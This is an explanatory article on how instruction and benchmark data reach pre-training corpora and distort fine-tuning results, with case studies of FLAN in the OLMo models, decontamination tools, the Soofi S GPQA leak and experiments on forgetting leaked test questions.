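# Contamination of fine-tuning benchmarks by pre-training data: how to tell whether an instruction dataset was already seen

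## What does it mean for an instruction dataset to have been seen already?

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a language model to a particular use, such as answering requests. Researchers usually evaluate a new dataset or training method by fine-tuning an existing model with it and measuring how much the model's test scores rise. Crediting the rise to the dataset or method assumes that the model had not already seen the material. One way this assumption fails is benchmark contamination, where the test questions appear in the text that trained the model. In fine-tuning research, the model may also have seen the fine-tuning examples, other exercises of the same type, or the facts that the examples contain.

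### The stages of training

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large text corpus. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) divides this stage into a long stable phase and a shorter annealing phase, also called mid-training, for which developers tend to pick higher-quality data. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the data in mid-training shift from general web text towards code, science and worked reasoning, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model's weights, drops quickly to almost zero.

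Pre-training and mid-training produce the base model. It is then fine-tuned, either through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers, or through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good answers. An instruction dataset is a collection of written requests paired with answers, and is normally used for SFT.

Models described as "base" have often already been trained on instruction data. Mid-training has no standard definition, so Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) wrote a working one in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, and they list instruction-formatted data among its typical ingredients. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports an annealing mix in which 351 billion of 1,263 billion tokens (27.8%) come from an SFT-style dataset.

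### What a fine-tuning experiment claims

The result of a fine-tuning experiment is, at bottom, a subtraction:

gain = score after fine-tuning − score before fine-tuning

The researchers credit the gain to the dataset or the method. A well-known case is FLAN, which Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, introduced as the name of a model and which now also stands for a family of instruction datasets. They took a base model with 137 billion parameters, fine-tuned it on several dozen language tasks phrased as instructions, and tested it on types of task that they had held back. On the first round of ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, the score rose from 39.6% to 47.7%, where guessing yields 33.3%. The 8.1 points are the gain. (It is not a perfectly clean subtraction. The untuned model coped badly with instructions, so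 Wei and colleagues gave it differently worded prompts.)

A second design holds the base model fixed and changes the dataset. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter model separately on several instruction collections and tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 50.3% after training on their new collection, 46.1% after a collection named P3++ and 41.4% after the original FLAN data. Using the same base model cancels out the effect of earlier exposure only if the model had seen all the collections equally, or none of them, before fine-tuning.

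It is harder to say how much the base model's pre-training matters in general. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, instruction-tuned 90 models, using a 37-task subset of FLAN for the standard version. They found that a tuned model's performance on a task correlates significantly with its base model's performance when the base model is given a few worked examples in the prompt. They infer that pre-training data limit what the tuned model can solve. The correlation cannot isolate the effect of any single text in the corpus, but it suggests that the base model is not a blank starting point.

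### The construction of FLAN

Wei and colleagues took all of FLAN's examples from 62 existing public datasets, which they sorted into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, summarization, sentiment analysis and natural language inference. For each dataset they wrote ten templates by hand. A template is a form of words with gaps for the parts of an example, and during training each example went into a randomly chosen one. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so that the model had to write a film review to match a given verdict, for example, instead of judging a given review. They used at most 30,000 training examples from each dataset to keep the large ones from dominating.

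Wei and colleagues' rule for an "unseen" task was strict for its time. If they tested on one dataset in a cluster, they excluded every dataset in that cluster from instruction tuning. The rule did not cover pre-training data, but they acknowledged this gap and tried to address it with a separate check for overlapping text.

The later Flan 2022 collection is much bigger, with 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. Longpre and colleagues combined the original FLAN, P3 and Super-Natural Instructions, and added datasets of reasoning, dialogue and programming. They also varied the format of the examples. Prompts contain zero, two, three or five worked examples, and some call for step-by-step reasoning. The instruction may come before or after the worked examples, and the possible answers may or may not be listed. For datasets without reversed versions, they generated three reversed examples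 for every ten regular ones. Competing collections drew on the same sources, and Longpre and colleagues estimate that about 94% of the tasks in OPT-IML, a collection from the same period, are also in Flan 2022.

One source example can therefore exist in many wordings. Wei and colleagues print an example from ANLI, a natural language inference dataset in which the task is to decide whether a statement (the hypothesis) follows from a passage (the premise). The premise is a short biography of the German singer Joey Heindle, who won one television show and came fifth in another despite bad reviews from the jury every week. The hypothesis is that he "was highly disliked by people on television", and the correct answer is yes.

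In the original dataset, this item is a record with three fields, the last of which is a label. The T5 format turns it into a string that starts with a tag for the dataset and marks the two texts as "hypothesis" and "premise". In the GPT-3 format, the passage comes first and the statement is followed by "true, false, or neither?" The FLAN version is phrased as an ordinary question with the options yes, no and impossible to say. A reversed template might contain the biography and a request for a statement that follows from it, with the original hypothesis as the answer. All of these versions contain the same information, so a model trained on any of them has already seen the item.

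### Four kinds of prior exposure

*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no unified definition of contamination. In practice, most people mean leaked test questions. For a 2024 workshop, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues compiled 432 findings of contamination in corpora and models (*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*). Of these, 317 concerned test splits, which researchers reserve for scoring, and 95 concerned development splits, which they use to tune settings. Only 20 concerned training splits. These counts probably reflect what contributors looked for at least as much as what the corpora contain.

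*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) widens the idea of contamination beyond test data to include task contamination, the presence of training examples for the task in the pre-training data. If a model was pre-trained on such examples, it is wrong to describe a later test as its first exposure to the task. For fine-tuning experiments, it helps to distinguish more finely between four kinds of prior exposure, each of which the Heindle item can illustrate.

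Suppose first that the item belongs to the training split, on which a researcher is about to fine-tune a model. If the pre-training corpus contained the biography, the statement and the answer, this is training-split exposure, and the fine-tuning will repeat material the model has already been trained on.

If the same item is in the test split and the corpus contained it with its answer, this is test-split exposure, which is contamination in the usual sense. The model may then be able to answer without working out anything about the passage.

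Task exposure needs no copy of the Heindle item at all. It is enough that the corpus held other inference questions, for instance from SNLI, an older dataset of the same type. Sainz and colleagues list SNLI among the evaluation sets that contributors found in C4, the Pile and OSCAR, three corpora in common use for pre-training. A model that has met many such questions knows what the exercise is and which answers are on offer. Li and Flanigan insist that the label must be there as well: a model that has met an input without its answer has not met the task. (Their term also takes in training-split exposure, so the two vocabularies do not match exactly.)

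A model may have seen only the biography. This is fact exposure, where the model has seen the facts in some wording but never the question. ANLI took the passages for its first two rounds from Wikipedia, which most large corpora include, and nearly all the overlaps that Wei and colleagues found for these rounds were in the passages, not the hypotheses. They reasonably judged this exposure harmless for the inference task, since the prompt supplies the passage anyway and the model still has to judge a new statement against it. But the exposure matters if a researcher turns the same biography into a question without the passage, such as where Heindle finished in the ninth season of *Deutschland sucht den Superstar*, and fine-tunes a model on it to teach a new fact. The model may have already learned from Wikipedia that Heindle finished fifth.

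| Prior exposure | What the base model had already met | What it chiefly threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Training split | The examples that the experiment will fine-tune on | The measured gain, because some of the learning took place earlier |
| Test split | The questions that the experiment will score | The starting score, which may reflect recall |
| Task | Other examples of the same kind of task or format | The comparison between models, if one has had more practice than another |
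| Facts | The facts in the fine-tuning data, in any wording | The claim that the model learned something new |

The last column names only the main threat in each case. For example, a starting score that is too high also leaves less room for a gain, and leaked test questions also make comparisons between models unreliable. The kinds can also overlap. Some developers deliberately include FLAN in the pre-training mix, and the resulting base model has probably been exposed to both training examples and task formats, as well as some of the facts.

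### Exposure, memorization and inflation

Finding a text in the pre-training corpus shows that the model was exposed to it, but not that the model memorized it or that its score is inflated. Memorization means the model can reproduce the text or the answer that went with it. Inflation means the score is higher than it would have been without the exposure. A model can also memorize a text without its score being inflated.

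Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, separated memorization from inflation by experiment. They trained BERT, a small model that learns by filling in masked words, on Wikipedia mixed with labelled sentences from a sentiment dataset, including half of the test sentences. Before fine-tuning, they measured how much better the model filled in the masked label for the test sentences it had been trained on than for the others, and took the difference as memorization. They then fine-tuned the model on the task and measured the difference in test accuracy between the two halves. They called this difference exploitation, and it amounts to inflation.

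With 200 copies of the sentiment data in a small corpus, memorization reached 60% and exploitation almost 40%. With 100 copies in a larger corpus of 600 million tokens, memorization was still 15%, but exploitation fell below 1%, so the model had memorized labels with almost no benefit on the test. When the contaminated text came early in training, exploitation rose as high as 17% and exceeded the memorization that the masked-word test could detect. These models were tiny by present standards, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones. But one clear case in each direction is enough to show that memorization and exploitation are distinct, and *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) still uses this distinction.

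For newer models, Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured inflation directly. He built 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible values, only one of them correct, and nothing in the task to reveal which. He then trained pairs of adapters, small sets of extra weights that attach to a model. One adapter in each pair learned the answers to half of the tasks and the other learned the rest, so every task had a score with exposure and a score without. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. Accuracy still rose by 3.21 to 10.31 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and by 2.80 to 5.60 points when he restructured them more deeply.

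The effect was modest. Each adapter had trained on every answer 64 times, in two formats, yet accuracy reached only 28% to 36%, against 25% for guessing. This is partly because Singh applied the adapters at less than half strength. The results therefore show that exposure can inflate scores, even after a change of wording, but they can't be used to estimate how much a leak in ordinary pre-training would add.

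Exposure to instruction data can also have no measurable effect. In the mid-training experiments of Liu and colleagues, a mix with 5% FLAN data made almost no difference to later fine-tuning. Their largest model, with a billion parameters, reached a loss (its prediction error on held-out examples) of 0.942 on grade-school mathematics problems both with and without FLAN in the mix. A mix with 12% mathematical data lowered the loss to 0.851. Instruction format alone seems to have done little for models of this size when the content was very different from the target task.

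A model may reproduce a text that someone has removed from its corpus. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected passages of 50 tokens that a model could finish word for word from the first 25. They deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of the passages. Some had near-duplicates elsewhere in the corpus, some survived in shorter fragments, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that any competent model could continue. When the filter also removed partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. Most of the apparent recall without exposure therefore resulted from treating only exact copies as the same text.

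## How does instruction data get into pre-training corpora?

Some developers put instruction data into the training mix on purpose, because it raises the base model's scores and prepares the model for fine-tuning. Instruction data can also get in by accident, when a web crawl picks up a copy or a rewriting program paraphrases it. Developers can document what they add on purpose, and a few give exact token counts, but nobody has a list of what got in by accident.

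### FLAN in the OLMo models

Developers sometimes add instruction data to pre-training corpora deliberately. This is easiest to trace in OLMo, a family of language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its training data along with the models. Ai2 trained three generations of OLMo on FLAN, an instruction dataset, before any fine-tuning.

Ai2 included FLAN in Dolma 1.7, a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens released in April 2024. According to Ai2's *OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024), 10.4% of the corpus comes from sources, including FLAN, chosen to teach specialized knowledge or complex reasoning. Ai2 trained the 7-billion-parameter model of the same name in two stages, both of which included FLAN. The first used 2 trillion tokens from the whole corpus. The second used another 50 billion tokens from a curated subset, including all of Ai2's FLAN data, while the learning rate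 fell to zero. A later, cleaned copy of that FLAN data contained 17 billion tokens, so FLAN probably supplied about a third of the second stage's tokens.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) lists no FLAN among the 3.9 trillion tokens of first-stage data for the next generation of models. The team moved FLAN to mid-training, where it accounts for 17.0 billion tokens of a pool called Dolmino Mix 1124. The 7B model trained on half of the FLAN data, as part of the smallest of three mixes drawn from this pool. The 13B and 32B models are each an average of four training runs, three of which went through all of the FLAN data once and one of which went through it twice.

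*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) cut FLAN to 5% of a 100-billion-token mid-training mix, but added 1.1 billion tokens from Tulu 3 SFT, Ai2's supervised fine-tuning collection, and about 8.3 billion tokens of worked reasoning, much of it written by other models. Roughly 14% of the mix, including FLAN, therefore resembles fine-tuning data.

| Model | Mid-training run | FLAN tokens seen | Share of the run |
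|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1.7-7B | 50 billion tokens | about 17 billion (estimate) | about a third (estimate) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 50 billion tokens | about 8.5 billion | 16.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B and 32B | 100 billion tokens, three runs | 17 billion in each | 16.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B and 32B | 300 billion tokens, one run | about 34 billion (two passes) | 11.3% |
| Olmo 3 | 100 billion tokens | 5.0 billion | 5.0% |

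The Tulu data used to train Olmo 3 differ from the published collection. Ettinger and colleagues put back examples that Ai2 had filtered out before publication, so a comparison with the public dataset would miss some of the training data. They also removed the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation and separated the messages with blank lines. In their tests, a model trained on these tokens in mid-training kept producing them in its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43% to zero, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. Removing the tokens also removes one of the most obvious signs that a base model was trained on conversations.

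A test on an intermediate version of the mix shows why the developers included instruction and reasoning data. Ettinger and colleagues trained one model with that data and one without it, for the same number of tokens. The model trained with the data scored higher on every group of base-model benchmarks, with an average of 50.7 compared with 48.8.

### The 24-point rise on MMLU

Ai2 reported that OLMo 1.7-7B scored 52 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, which was a 24-point improvement. FLAN, which was new in the corpus and includes many exam-like questions, may account for some of the gain, but Ai2 made many other changes at the same time. It replaced the code collection and added new scientific and mathematical text. It also removed 48% of the tokens from one of the main web sources through further deduplication, and used a new classifier to filter documents for quality. Beyond the data, it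 introduced the two-stage training schedule, altered the architecture and doubled the context length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. Ai2 attributes the improvement to the combination of better data, staged training and architecture. Isolating FLAN's effect would require two models that differ only in whether their training data included FLAN, and the announcement reports no such pair.

In their work on OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues came closer to this comparison. They continued training a 7B model, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, on several 50-billion-token mixes. With a mix of filtered web pages, reference works and mathematics, the model scored 62.3% on MMLU. When they replaced part of this mix with 6.7% FLAN and 0.5% questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, it scored 63.1%. Each score comes from a single run, so the 0.8-point difference may be partly noise.

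It is unknown how much of the 24-point gain in 2024 came from FLAN, but it may have been more than the gain of less than a point in OLMo 2. The OLMo 2 model was already at 59.8% before mid-training began, whereas the predecessor of OLMo 1.7 scored about 28%, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing. A model at that level may have a lot to gain from learning how multiple-choice questions work.

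### What decontamination removed and what it left

Decontamination means removing training text that matches benchmark items. Ai2's announcement of Dolma 1.7 describes deduplication and quality filtering, but no search for benchmark questions. Walsh and colleagues did search FLAN before using it in OLMo 2. They collected the training, validation and test examples of every task in their own evaluation suite and deleted any FLAN document with 10% or more overlapping n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens).

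Walsh and colleagues decontaminated their FLAN data against the suite they used to evaluate their base models. That suite covers multiple-choice exams, commonsense questions, reading comprehension, factual questions and arithmetic. It has no dataset for translation, summarization or natural language inference, so FLAN documents of these types stayed in unless they happened to share text with a task in the suite. If Ai2's selection from FLAN includes the ANLI item about Joey Heindle, for example, that item probably passed the filter. A researcher who wants to fine-tune OLMo 2 on ANLI should therefore expect that the model was exposed to the training split, even though Walsh and colleagues correctly label their FLAN data "decontaminated" with respect to their own suite.

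A model may have seen the training examples of a task in the suite. Walsh and colleagues deliberately added the GSM8K training split to the mid-training pool because the model was weak at mathematics. They also added 7,924 copies of GSM8K training problems with all the numbers replaced, and had another language model rewrite each training example in a different style.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues wrote a more thorough tool called decon. It samples n-grams at regular intervals from each training document and looks them up among the benchmarks' n-grams. When one matches, decon checks the n-grams on both sides of it and deletes the document if enough of them also match. Ettinger and colleagues removed matches to every split of every benchmark in their suite, including training splits, because they evaluate models on some benchmarks' training examples to get a larger sample.

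FLAN was one of the most contaminated sources. The fields of a benchmark item often appeared word for word with template text between them. Some sources contained complete validation or test splits. A leaked validation split can do as much damage as a leaked test split if developers use it to score their models. They do this with DROP, a reading benchmark, because its test questions are hidden, and FLAN can contain the validation questions. The tool found over 60,000 training examples from DROP alone in FLAN and other sources.

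That number gives some reason to doubt the earlier filter. Ettinger and colleagues say they took the FLAN subset and its preprocessing from OLMo 2, and DROP was already in the OLMo 2 suite. If they started from the filtered files, the 10% rule had let many DROP examples through.

Ettinger and colleagues applied the new tool to the data for mid-training and the long-context stage that follows, but not to the roughly 6 trillion tokens of the first stage. They reasoned that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. The tool compares wording, so it can also miss an item that poses the same problem in different words. As with OLMo 2, the training examples of FLAN tasks outside the evaluation suite remain in the data. This policy is sensible for a developer protecting its reported scores, but it does little for a researcher who later fine-tunes the model on one of the remaining tasks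 and wants to know what the model learned from fine-tuning.

### What other developers disclose

FLAN looks small next to the synthetic instruction data that have since become available for pre-training. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) announced the public release of Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, a pre-training dataset of SFT-style examples in several languages, covering science, academic subjects and reasoning. Four months later, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) announced further synthetic collections for scientific reasoning and scientific programming.

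Anyone may train on these releases, so an instruction dataset from one developer can end up in another developer's base model. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) used NVIDIA's data for much of the corpus of Soofi S, an open model from a German research consortium. Their paper, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, lists about 1.57 trillion tokens of SFT data in the first-phase pool of 23 trillion, counting repetitions. This is about ninety times the amount of FLAN data in OLMo 2. The second-phase pool of 6.3 trillion tokens has another 0.93 trillion. A coarser breakdown in the paper gives SFT a smaller share of both pools, apparently because some of the data is counted under other headings. In the final phase, which teaches the model to handle very long texts, SFT data make up about 73% of the pool.

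Part of the second-phase pre-training data for Soofi S comes from collections that NVIDIA published for post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning. These collections cover competitive programming, mathematical proofs, instruction following, safety and other areas. A researcher who fine-tuned Soofi S on one of them would be repeating material from its pre-training, but could easily discover this from the source list.

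Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) released *GAPERON*, a suite of French and English models from the French research institute Inria, with variants trained on different amounts of instruction and benchmark data. The Young variant's training data included only a tiny fraction of SFT-like or mid-training data. Pepper continued training from Young with growing shares of SFT-like data, including the training sets of some benchmarks. For Garlic, Godey and colleagues also deliberately added benchmark test sets to study the effects of contamination. Few developers release base models with known differences in exposure.

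Most developers disclose far less about their training data. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading work on reinforcement learning for reasoning builds on models such as Qwen 3, whose developers release the weights but do not reveal the pre-training or mid-training data. When Walsh and colleagues compared OLMo 2 with other models, they could not establish how many tokens Mistral's models had trained on. For Qwen 2.5, they had only a maximum of 18 trillion tokens, because the developers declined to give exact counts for each model size. Droste and colleagues also complain that many releases report little more than a total for their training data.

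The total size of a pre-training corpus does not show whether a developer used FLAN, a private instruction collection or no instruction data at all. But developers who publish their mixes have found instruction data useful late in pre-training, and those who keep theirs private have the same incentive to use it. Unless the developer states otherwise, it is reasonable to assume that a recent base model was trained on some.

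### Copies on the web and the filters that favour them

Most benchmarks and instruction datasets are public files. People upload copies to code-hosting sites, turn the questions into online quizzes and discuss the answers in forums. Web crawlers then collect this material when they visit those pages. This is presumably how evaluation sets such as SNLI reached C4 and the Pile, neither of which was meant to contain benchmarks.

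Instruction data can enter pre-training through code corpora, because researchers often publish a benchmark in the same repository as the program that scores it. For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues kept code only from repositories with at least two GitHub stars. This kind of filter removes obscure copies, but the repository of a well-known benchmark will usually pass. Programming benchmarks are especially exposed because their tasks and solutions may come from public code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites leakage into training data and flawed tests as reasons for abandoning a benchmark of software repairs that the company had released in August 2024.

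Quality filtering may increase the contamination of a corpus. Developers use small classifiers to score web pages and keep the highest-scoring ones. Godey and colleagues found that classifiers of this type tend to give leaked benchmark items very high scores. This happens because a classifier trained to recognize educational text gives high scores to clear, correct and well-organized writing on academic subjects, such as an exam question with its answer.

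Suppose that one page in a million contains leaked test questions, and that a filter keeps the highest-scoring tenth of all pages. If every leaked page passes the filter, the rate rises tenfold, to one page in 100,000. Some developers then repeat the best pages. Ettinger and colleagues showed the highest-scoring web pages to Olmo 3 up to seven times during the first stage of training, and drew the web pages for mid-training from the top 10%. So a leaked page with a high score could appear several times early in training and once more near the end.

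This finding about filter scores does not by itself establish how many leaked items a given model saw, since that also depends on how many copies were in the crawl. Godey and colleagues write only that filtering "may implicitly boost contamination levels". They trained their own classifier to judge writing quality instead of educational value, and the resulting Young models lagged behind most models of similar size on benchmarks. Less leakage could explain this, but a filter that does not look for educational pages will also leave the model with less academic knowledge, and the benchmark scores cannot separate the two effects.

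Filters can also favour text that resembles instruction data. Walsh and colleagues selected web pages for OLMo 2's mid-training with a classifier whose examples of good text came partly from OpenHermes 2.5, an instruction dataset. Ai2 had already used the same dataset as an example of high-quality text for Dolma 1.7. Such a classifier is likely to select pages that read like helpful answers to questions. Training on these pages gives the base model practice in the format of instruction data, which is a form of task exposure, even if the corpus contains no copy of an instruction dataset.

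### Synthetic rewrites and the GPQA case

Developers increasingly use language models to rewrite existing text into new training data. Rewriting can preserve the content of a benchmark item while changing nearly all of its words, and the result may end up in data that isn't labelled as benchmark material. Some rewriting deliberately starts from benchmarks. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 similar problems from each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. With their solutions, these came to 1.14 billion tokens. Other rewriting starts from ordinary web pages. Olmo 3's training mix also contains 5.9 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions that a model wrote from discussions in academic sections of Reddit. If a discussion quoted an exam question, the rewritten version could enter the corpus in a form that an n-gram search would miss.

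A deliberate, well-documented rewrite of benchmark data can accidentally leak test questions, as happened with the model Soofi S. Its second phase included QA-base, a dataset that Droste and colleagues designed to contain paraphrased training splits of 25 standard benchmarks in English and German. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the pool. Shortly after the model's release in July 2026, outside users examined the published dataset and found that it also contained paraphrased questions from the evaluation set of GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The questions appeared in English and machine-translated German, and included items from GPQA-Diamond, the subset on which developers most often report scores.

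GPQA's evaluation questions got into QA-base because of how their split was named. GPQA has no training split. All its questions are in a single set, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, names such a set "train" by default. The program that assembled QA-base chose splits by name, so it treated the questions as training data. When Droste and colleagues checked the rest of QA-base, they found three more benchmarks with the same fault: TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. They had not reported scores on these three, but they had included GPQA among the benchmarks they called held-out.

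Monitoring during training did not reveal the contamination. The GPQA-Diamond score rose from 32.3% to 43.4% over the second phase without a sudden jump. Over the same period, the model gained 18.3 points on the programming benchmark HumanEval and 9.0 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, so an 11-point rise looked normal. A steady rise in a score is therefore not evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated.

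Soofi S has exactly the same architecture as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, and Droste and colleagues compared the two models to measure the effect of their data mix. Before the leak was discovered, the technology news site The Decoder listed a 9.6-point lead on GPQA-Diamond among the improvements from the mix in its first report on the release, *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). The mix included the leaked questions, but how much of the lead they account for is unknown, because Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores instead of retraining the model without those questions.

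They also published a corrected version of QA-base and recalculated the averages for all the models they compared. The Decoder quotes a project participant who argues that the episode vindicates open development, since outsiders could find the fault only because the data were public. The argument has some merit, because the same mistake in a private corpus would have produced the same smooth curve and the same 9.6 points, and outsiders would have had no data to inspect.

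To keep this from happening again, Droste and colleagues now check every split against a list based on the benchmark's original publication, which addresses the cause directly. They also screen the final training mix for n-gram overlap with their evaluation suite. That screen should catch verbatim copies, but it might well have missed the GPQA questions in QA-base, which were paraphrases and translations.

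## How does earlier exposure change a fine-tuning result?

Earlier exposure can make a fine-tuning dataset look worse than it is if the benefit of the exposure already shows in the base model's score, or better than it is if the benefit appears only after fine-tuning.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes three versions of a base model on the same mathematics problems with solutions, and scores each on the same test. The versions differ only in their pre-training data. One version's data included neither the training split nor the test questions, another's included the training split, and the third's included the test questions with their answers. All the numbers in this example are invented.

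| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Has seen the training split | 52% | 62% | 10 points |
| Has seen the test split | 41% | 66% | 25 points |

Fine-tuning on the dataset raises the clean model's score by 20 points. The model that saw the training split in pre-training had already learned much of what the dataset contains, so it starts 12 points higher but finishes only 2 points ahead, a gain of 10 points. A researcher who didn't know about the earlier exposure would report only half the gain that the dataset gives a clean model.

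Before fine-tuning, the model that has seen the test split scores almost the same as the clean one, because it can't yet recall the answers it has stored. Fine-tuning gives it practice with questions of this form, which helps it recall some of them. Five of its 25 points come from this recall, although the fine-tuning data contained no test question.

Both distortions follow from one identity. Call the exposed model's score minus the clean model's score, at the same point in training, its advantage. Then:

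measured gain = clean gain + (advantage after − advantage before)

This is 20 + (2 − 12) = 10 for exposure to the training split and 20 + (6 − 1) = 25 for exposure to the test split. Leaked test questions can also shrink the gain if the base model recalls the answers before fine-tuning. For example, a model that starts at 58% and finishes at 66% gains only 8 points.

Rankings can reverse in the same way. Suppose the clean model scores 60% after fine-tuning on dataset P and 55% after fine-tuning on dataset Q, but the researcher uses the base model that has already seen P. That model scores 52% before fine-tuning, 62% after fine-tuning on P, and 65% after fine-tuning on Q, whose problems are still new to it. Q now appears better by 3 points, although P is better by 5 points for a clean model. Using the same base model for both datasets does not prevent this error.

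Contamination can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose SFT brings a clean model to 60% and RL brings it to 62%, so RL is better. If the test questions had leaked into the base model's pre-training data, SFT might gain 6 extra points from memorized answers and RL only 2. SFT would then score 66% and RL 64%.

Researchers seldom have the clean version to compare with. The experiments below are informative because their authors trained one.

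### How far instruction data can raise the starting score

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes a series of small open models, compares two ways of continuing pre-training from the same checkpoint of a model with 1.9 billion parameters. Both runs lasted 50,000 steps with a falling learning rate. One used natural text, with a larger share of books, papers and encyclopedias than earlier in pre-training. The other used the same mix plus 7% instruction data.

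| Benchmark | Without instruction data | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 42.75 | 59.57 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 12.81 | 28.89 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.20 | 18.29 |
| HellaSwag (everyday continuations) | 63.21 | 57.80 |

The developers consider the effect large enough to change the rankings on public leaderboards, and they released base models of both kinds so that others can account for it. The comparison does not separate the possible causes, which include new knowledge, practice with exam formats and leaked questions. But the drop in the HellaSwag score makes a general improvement in the model an unlikely explanation.

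The 7.5-point rise on MMLU is much larger than the 0.8 points OLMo 2 gained from a similar share of FLAN and forum questions, probably because OLMo 2 started from a higher score.

If the two Index models were fine-tuned on mathematics, one would start at 28.89% and the other at 12.81%. If both then reached the same score, fine-tuning would have added about 16 points less to the first model, because those points had already come from pre-training. Something similar may have happened at DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek added five million instruction samples late in pre-training and found gains comparable to those of supervised fine-tuning. The survey also cites developers who got better results by adding such data during pre-training than by leaving it to fine-tuning, but it treats the question of which is better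 as unresolved.

### How leaked test questions fade

Most controlled experiments on contamination add test questions to the pre-training corpus and measure the resulting advantage. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, studied how long that advantage lasts. They trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch and scattered questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks through the corpus, with some appearing four times and others as many as 144 times. For comparison, they kept 10,000 questions out of the corpus, after removing near-duplicates so that one question could not reveal the answer to another.

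They express training length as a multiple of the Chinchilla rule, a guideline of about 20 training tokens per parameter. At that length, the largest model correctly answered 52.1% of the new questions, 67.6% of those it had seen four times and 95.4% of those seen 144 times. Longer training weakened the effect. For the smallest model, 12 repetitions raised accuracy by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla length but had no measurable effect at fifteen times that length.

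In another experiment, they put all the leaked questions into one early stretch of training. After the model had then trained on new, clean text for five times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, it did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions it had never seen. When the clean text was instead the same 100 million tokens repeated, the model kept part of its advantage on the leaked questions.

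Forgetting was also fast in a larger model. Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of four benchmarks partway through the training of Ai2's OLMo-7B, and its average accuracy rose by 17 points. Continuing training for 13% of the remaining time removed 87% of that gain.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the weight-decay setting, each step multiplies the existing weights by (1 − γλ). The direct contribution of an update at step *s* therefore shrinks by step *t* to the fraction

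w = (1 − γ₍ₛ₊₁₎λ) × (1 − γ₍ₛ₊₂₎λ) × … × (1 − γ₍ₜ₎λ)

For example, with a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, the fraction falls to 1% after about 154,000 steps. Models forgot faster than this in the experiments, so Bordt and colleagues use the formula as a cautious guide to large training runs. They estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training.

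The same formula is much less reassuring about instruction data added in mid-training, because few steps follow and the learning rate is close to zero, so the fraction stays close to one. However, a low learning rate also means that each example changes the weights less, so late data are not necessarily remembered best. More importantly for fine-tuning research, Bordt and colleagues tested their models only after pre-training. A model that no longer shows any benefit at that point may still retain something that fine-tuning can bring out.

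### How fine-tuning brings them back

Kocyigit and Yildirim tested this possibility in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026). They used four base models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. They continued pre-training each model on 25 billion tokens, once with clean data and once with contaminated data. To contaminate the data, they inserted five copies of the test sets of GSM8K and MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, at random in the first 2 billion tokens. More than 23 billion clean tokens followed.

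They then fine-tuned the clean and contaminated models on the benchmarks' training splits, which contained no test questions. Some runs used SFT on worked solutions. Others used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of RL in which the model generates several answers to each question, sixteen in this case, and is trained to produce answers like those that score above the group's average. In mathematics, the largest single reward was for the correct number, and smaller rewards were for answers in the required format.

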